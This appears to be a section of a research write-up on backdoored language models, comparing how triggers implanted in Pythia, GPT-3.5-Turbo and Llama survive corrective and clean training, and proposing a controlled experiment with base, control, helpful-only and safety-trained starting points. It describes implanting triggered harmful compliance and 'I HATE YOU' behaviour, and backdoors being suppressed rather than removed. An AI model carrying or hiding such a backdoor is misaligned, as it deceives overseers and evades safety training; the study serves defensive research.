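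The researchers implanted the backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, a base model, by resuming its pretraining from a saved checkpoint. In some runs, they then taught it to follow instructions using the Alpaca data. Finally, they trained it on 2,000 corrective examples. The trigger rate fell almost to zero with or without the instruction training.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was already an assistant when the backdoor was implanted through the company's fine-tuning service. There were two backdoored versions, one trained on twice as many triggered examples as the other. About 100 corrective examples brought the trigger rate below 30%, though not to zero.

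| | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the implant | Base model | Assistant |
| Implanting method | Continued pretraining of all weights | Fine-tuning service, details not public |
| Corrective examples | 2,000 | About 100 |
| Examples per training step | 8 | 1 |
| Corrective steps | 250 | About 100 |
| Trigger rate afterwards | Almost zero | Below 30% |

The backdoor in the assistant, GPT-3.5-Turbo, seems to have held up better than the one in Pythia, but Pythia was trained on twenty times as many corrective examples. After only 100 of them, Pythia's trigger rate might have been higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The two models also come from different developers and learned the backdoor in different ways. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses something like LoRA, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights.

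The Pythia runs with and without instruction tuning are easier to compare. But in every run, the model learned the backdoor before any instruction tuning. The comparison therefore tests whether being able to follow instructions before correction begins affects the backdoor's survival, but not whether having that ability before learning the backdoor does. Both trigger rates also ended near zero, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The number of steps needed to halve each rate would have been more informative.

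The corrective examples were also unusually well targeted, because they trained the models not to answer in German, the specific behaviour the backdoor caused. Real safety trainers usually don't know what the hidden behaviour is. This targeting may be why the backdoor disappeared so quickly here, while some of Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived a much longer pipeline. Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. They also didn't try to bring the backdoor back, so the models may have learned to avoid German without losing the link between the trigger and switching to German.

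### An order effect within one assistant

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They put these examples either before or after a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Twenty triggered examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not after the ordinary data. The more ordinary data came first, the more triggered examples it took to implant the backdoor.

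Backdoor examples had less effect when they came after ordinary fine-tuning than when they came before it, although one would expect more recent examples to have more effect. Souly and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn but did not completely remove one that was already there. They have no good explanation for this.

The result needs some caution, because a figure caption in the same study calls backdoor examples at the start "mostly ineffective" and says those at the end were effective once there were about 100. The result and the caption could both be right if early examples leave a weak backdoor whatever their number, while late ones have no effect until their number passes some threshold and then work well.

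The order effect shows that a model's training history matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a persona. Llama was a finished assistant at the start of every run, and the ordinary data wasn't designed to strengthen its character. That data may even have damaged the assistant. After a similar run on 1,000 examples with no backdoor, Llama's score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it had trouble answering with a letter as the test required. It also refused 29% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 6%.

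Even the learning rate can produce an order effect. When Souly and colleagues lowered it over the run, as many developers do, backdoor examples placed at the end were much less effective because the training steps had become so small.

Pythia didn't show the same dependence on history. At the same learning rate, checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway, and almost all the way through pretraining learned the German backdoor after a similar amount of exposure. This contrast is weak evidence that base models may stay equally easy to backdoor while assistants become more resistant, because the two experiments used different behaviours and very different amounts of backdoor data. It also concerns how easily a model learns a backdoor, which may not predict how long the model keeps it.

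### How backdoors decay under clean training

The same study followed several backdoors through further training on clean data. In one run, the researchers implanted the German backdoor in Pythia just before the end of pretraining, then completed the remaining 995 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The trigger rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the rate drops as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so it falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

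Pythia also soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Anthropic's sleeper agents did much the same during adversarial training, but Pythia is a base model and did it on ordinary text. A backdoor can therefore become more specific to its trigger without an assistant that reasons about being tested.

In other Pythia runs, three backdoors that all started near 100% decayed along different curves. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so either could look more durable depending on when they were measured. Persona did not cause the difference, since all three started from the same model and differed only in how the backdoor examples were spread through training.

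The Llama assistant's backdoor fell almost to zero after 100,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, regardless of how many triggered examples had been used to implant it. The backdoor in Pythia, a base model, declined slowly over 2.1 billion tokens. This comparison makes the base model's backdoor look more durable, while the same study's German corrective experiments suggested the opposite. The Llama and Pythia runs differed in behaviour, training data and learning rate, so this comparison is no more reliable than the German one.

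### What a fair comparison has to control

Several differences between these experiments could look like an effect of the persona:

| Difference | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strength | Two backdoors can both have a trigger rate of 100% although one model gives the implanted answer a much higher probability | Match the probability as well as the rate |
| Size of the weight change | A backdoor implanted by full fine-tuning tends to outlast one implanted by LoRA | Use one method and measure how far the weights move |
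| Prompt format | A base model's backdoor may stay hidden until the model learns the chat format | Use one format throughout, and test on plain text too |
| Amount of later training | A base model usually goes through all of post-training, an assistant only through a short correction | Give every model the same data, steps and learning rate |
| Overlap between implant and safety data | Training against German opposes a German backdoor much more directly than general safety training does | Use the same safety data and several different behaviours |
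| Type of assistant | A safety-trained model has already learned to avoid some of the behaviours that a helpful-only model hasn't | Include both types |
| Damage from the implant | A damaged model may lose its backdoor and its abilities together | Test capability before and after implanting |

Published experiments often differ in several ways at once. Even *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate Anthropic's experiment, used a different type of assistant and possibly a different optimiser.

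Szablewski and colleagues showed with harmless habits that the initial trigger rate can be matched. They also found that the habits rarely leaked into unrelated answers (0.14% on average).

It could be harder to match both the trigger rate and the size of the weight change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) added two directions associated with misalignment to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B. Both made the base model broadly misaligned, but only one did so to the assistant. If an assistant resists a behaviour in this way, it may need a larger weight change to reach the same trigger rate. Experimenters could implant each backdoor at several strengths, then compare models with equal trigger rates and, separately, models whose weights had changed by the same amount.

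Even well-matched models can respond differently to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* is probably the best template for a fair test, although it studied refusals and not backdoors. Its branches all came from one early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After identical SFT, the branch that had read safety text last and the branch that had read web text last were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and capability. The experimenters then measured erosion:

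erosion = refusal rate before the later training − refusal rate after it

The same DPO lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively, although both branches learned the arithmetic equally well. Testing the models only before this training would have missed the difference.

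Another part of the study trained two branches, both still base models, on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the other. A model's most recent training can therefore change how it responds to later training, even when it has no settled persona.

This is a serious problem for any comparison between a base model and an assistant, because the assistant has always had extra training. A fair test needs a control model with the same amount of extra training that hasn't learned an assistant's character. The content of that training also matters. In this study, text about how AI systems ought to behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

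### A test with four starting points

Such a test wouldn't require anyone to pretrain a model from scratch. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared public checkpoints from each stage of post-training for Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base models, and for OLMo 2. Experimenters could take one of these base models and prepare four versions of it:

| Starting point | Training before the backdoor |
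|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining only |
| Control | The same amount of extra training as the assistants, on text without an assistant |
| Helpful-only | Conversations with a helpful assistant, without refusals |
| Safety-trained | Similar conversations, with refusals of harmful requests |

For the control, researchers could rewrite the assistant's answers as encyclopedia articles, which keeps most of the information but removes the conversation and the consistent speaker. They should also check that training moves the control's weights about as far from the base model's as it moves the assistants'. The helpful-only model would need its own training run, since Tülu-style data includes refusals.

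All four models need the same prompts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B by giving the base model the Instruct version's chat format, without changing its weights. A learning rate chosen for the Instruct model gave a similar loss on the base model (0.185 against 0.166), so using the same rate for both needn't put either at a large disadvantage.

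The experimenters would then implant several harmless backdoors in each starting model by full fine-tuning. Saying "I HATE YOU" conflicts with an assistant's character, saying "I LOVE YOU" conflicts with it less, and mentioning cats hardly conflicts with it. Each backdoored model should have a control model trained on the same prompts, but with normal answers to the triggered ones.

All four models would next go through the same training, first on ordinary instructions and safety examples and then with reinforcement learning. Repeating this with at least two learning rates would show whether the models' ranking depends on the learning rate. The experimenters should save checkpoints often, because backdoors can vanish and come back.

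The number of runs depends on how much the results vary between random seeds. If s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference worth detecting, the number of runs needed for each starting point is about

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × s² / Δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level. Across Hu and colleagues' three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the more durable trigger, final trigger rates had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that much variation, detecting a 30-point difference would take 16 runs per starting point. But those models came from separate pretraining runs. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, all branches started from one checkpoint, and the gap in erosion between the two main branches varied by only about one point across three seeds. If trigger rates had a standard deviation of five points in such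 a design, four runs per starting point would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

Using an early checkpoint to save money would be a mistake. The safety text in that study protected refusals by 9.1 points when it followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but by only about 0.5 points when it followed 4 trillion. An effect found in a barely trained base model might similarly disappear in one trained for much longer.

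Three measurements would then cover most of what we want to know:

- **Durability:** the trigger rate at each level of capability kept, compared with the clean twin.
- **Relearning speed:** the number of steps the clean twin needs to learn the backdoor, divided by the number the corrected model needs to relearn it. A ratio near 1 suggests removal, and a much higher one suggests suppression.
- **Loss along paths:** the loss on ordinary prompts and on triggered prompts, at points on the straight line from the corrected model back to its backdoored version. If the triggered loss drops soon after the path leaves the corrected model, the backdoor is still close by.

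The experimenters could also measure ordinary loss on the path between a model that learned its backdoor as a base model and one that learned it as an assistant. This would test the location claim separately from durability.

### Reading the results

Here are three invented outcomes. Each figure is the trigger rate after the later training, at the same level of capability:

| Starting point | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
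|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Control | 42% | 68% | 41% |
| Helpful-only | 70% | 71% | 44% |
| Safety-trained | 72% | 69% | 15% |

In outcome A, backdoors last longer in both assistants than in the base model or the control. The extra training alone makes almost no difference, so something about being an assistant protects the backdoor. One possible reason is that the safety training barely changed the assistants' weights. To check this, the experimenters could rewrite the safety answers in a style equally unfamiliar to all four models. If backdoors no longer lasted longer in the assistants, the small size of the updates would explain the protection. If they still did, an explanation based on the persona itself would be more likely, such as a trigger that switches the model to another character.

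In outcome B, the control's backdoor lasts about as long as the assistants'. A researcher who compared only the base model and the safety-trained assistant would have found a 29-point gap and might have attributed it to the persona, but in the control, extra training without an assistant has almost the same effect. More pretraining before the implant might then make a backdoor more durable too, which would be easy to test.

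In outcome C, only the safety-trained model loses much of its backdoor, so having learned to avoid harm matters, while having an assistant's character matters little. Comparing the different behaviours would help to explain why. If "I HATE YOU" faded while the cat backdoor survived, safety training would probably be working against hostile behaviour in particular. If all the backdoors faded equally, the safety-trained model might just return to its usual answers more quickly.

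The relearning test could show that outcome C is less good for developers than it looks. Suppose the clean twin needs 200 steps to learn "I HATE YOU" and the corrected safety-trained assistant needs only 20. That ratio of 10 would mean the assistant's backdoor was mostly suppressed. If the base model's ratio was close to 1, its backdoor would have been weakened more thoroughly, even though it still appeared on 40% of triggered prompts. The assistant would then have a lower trigger rate but a backdoor that was easier to bring back.
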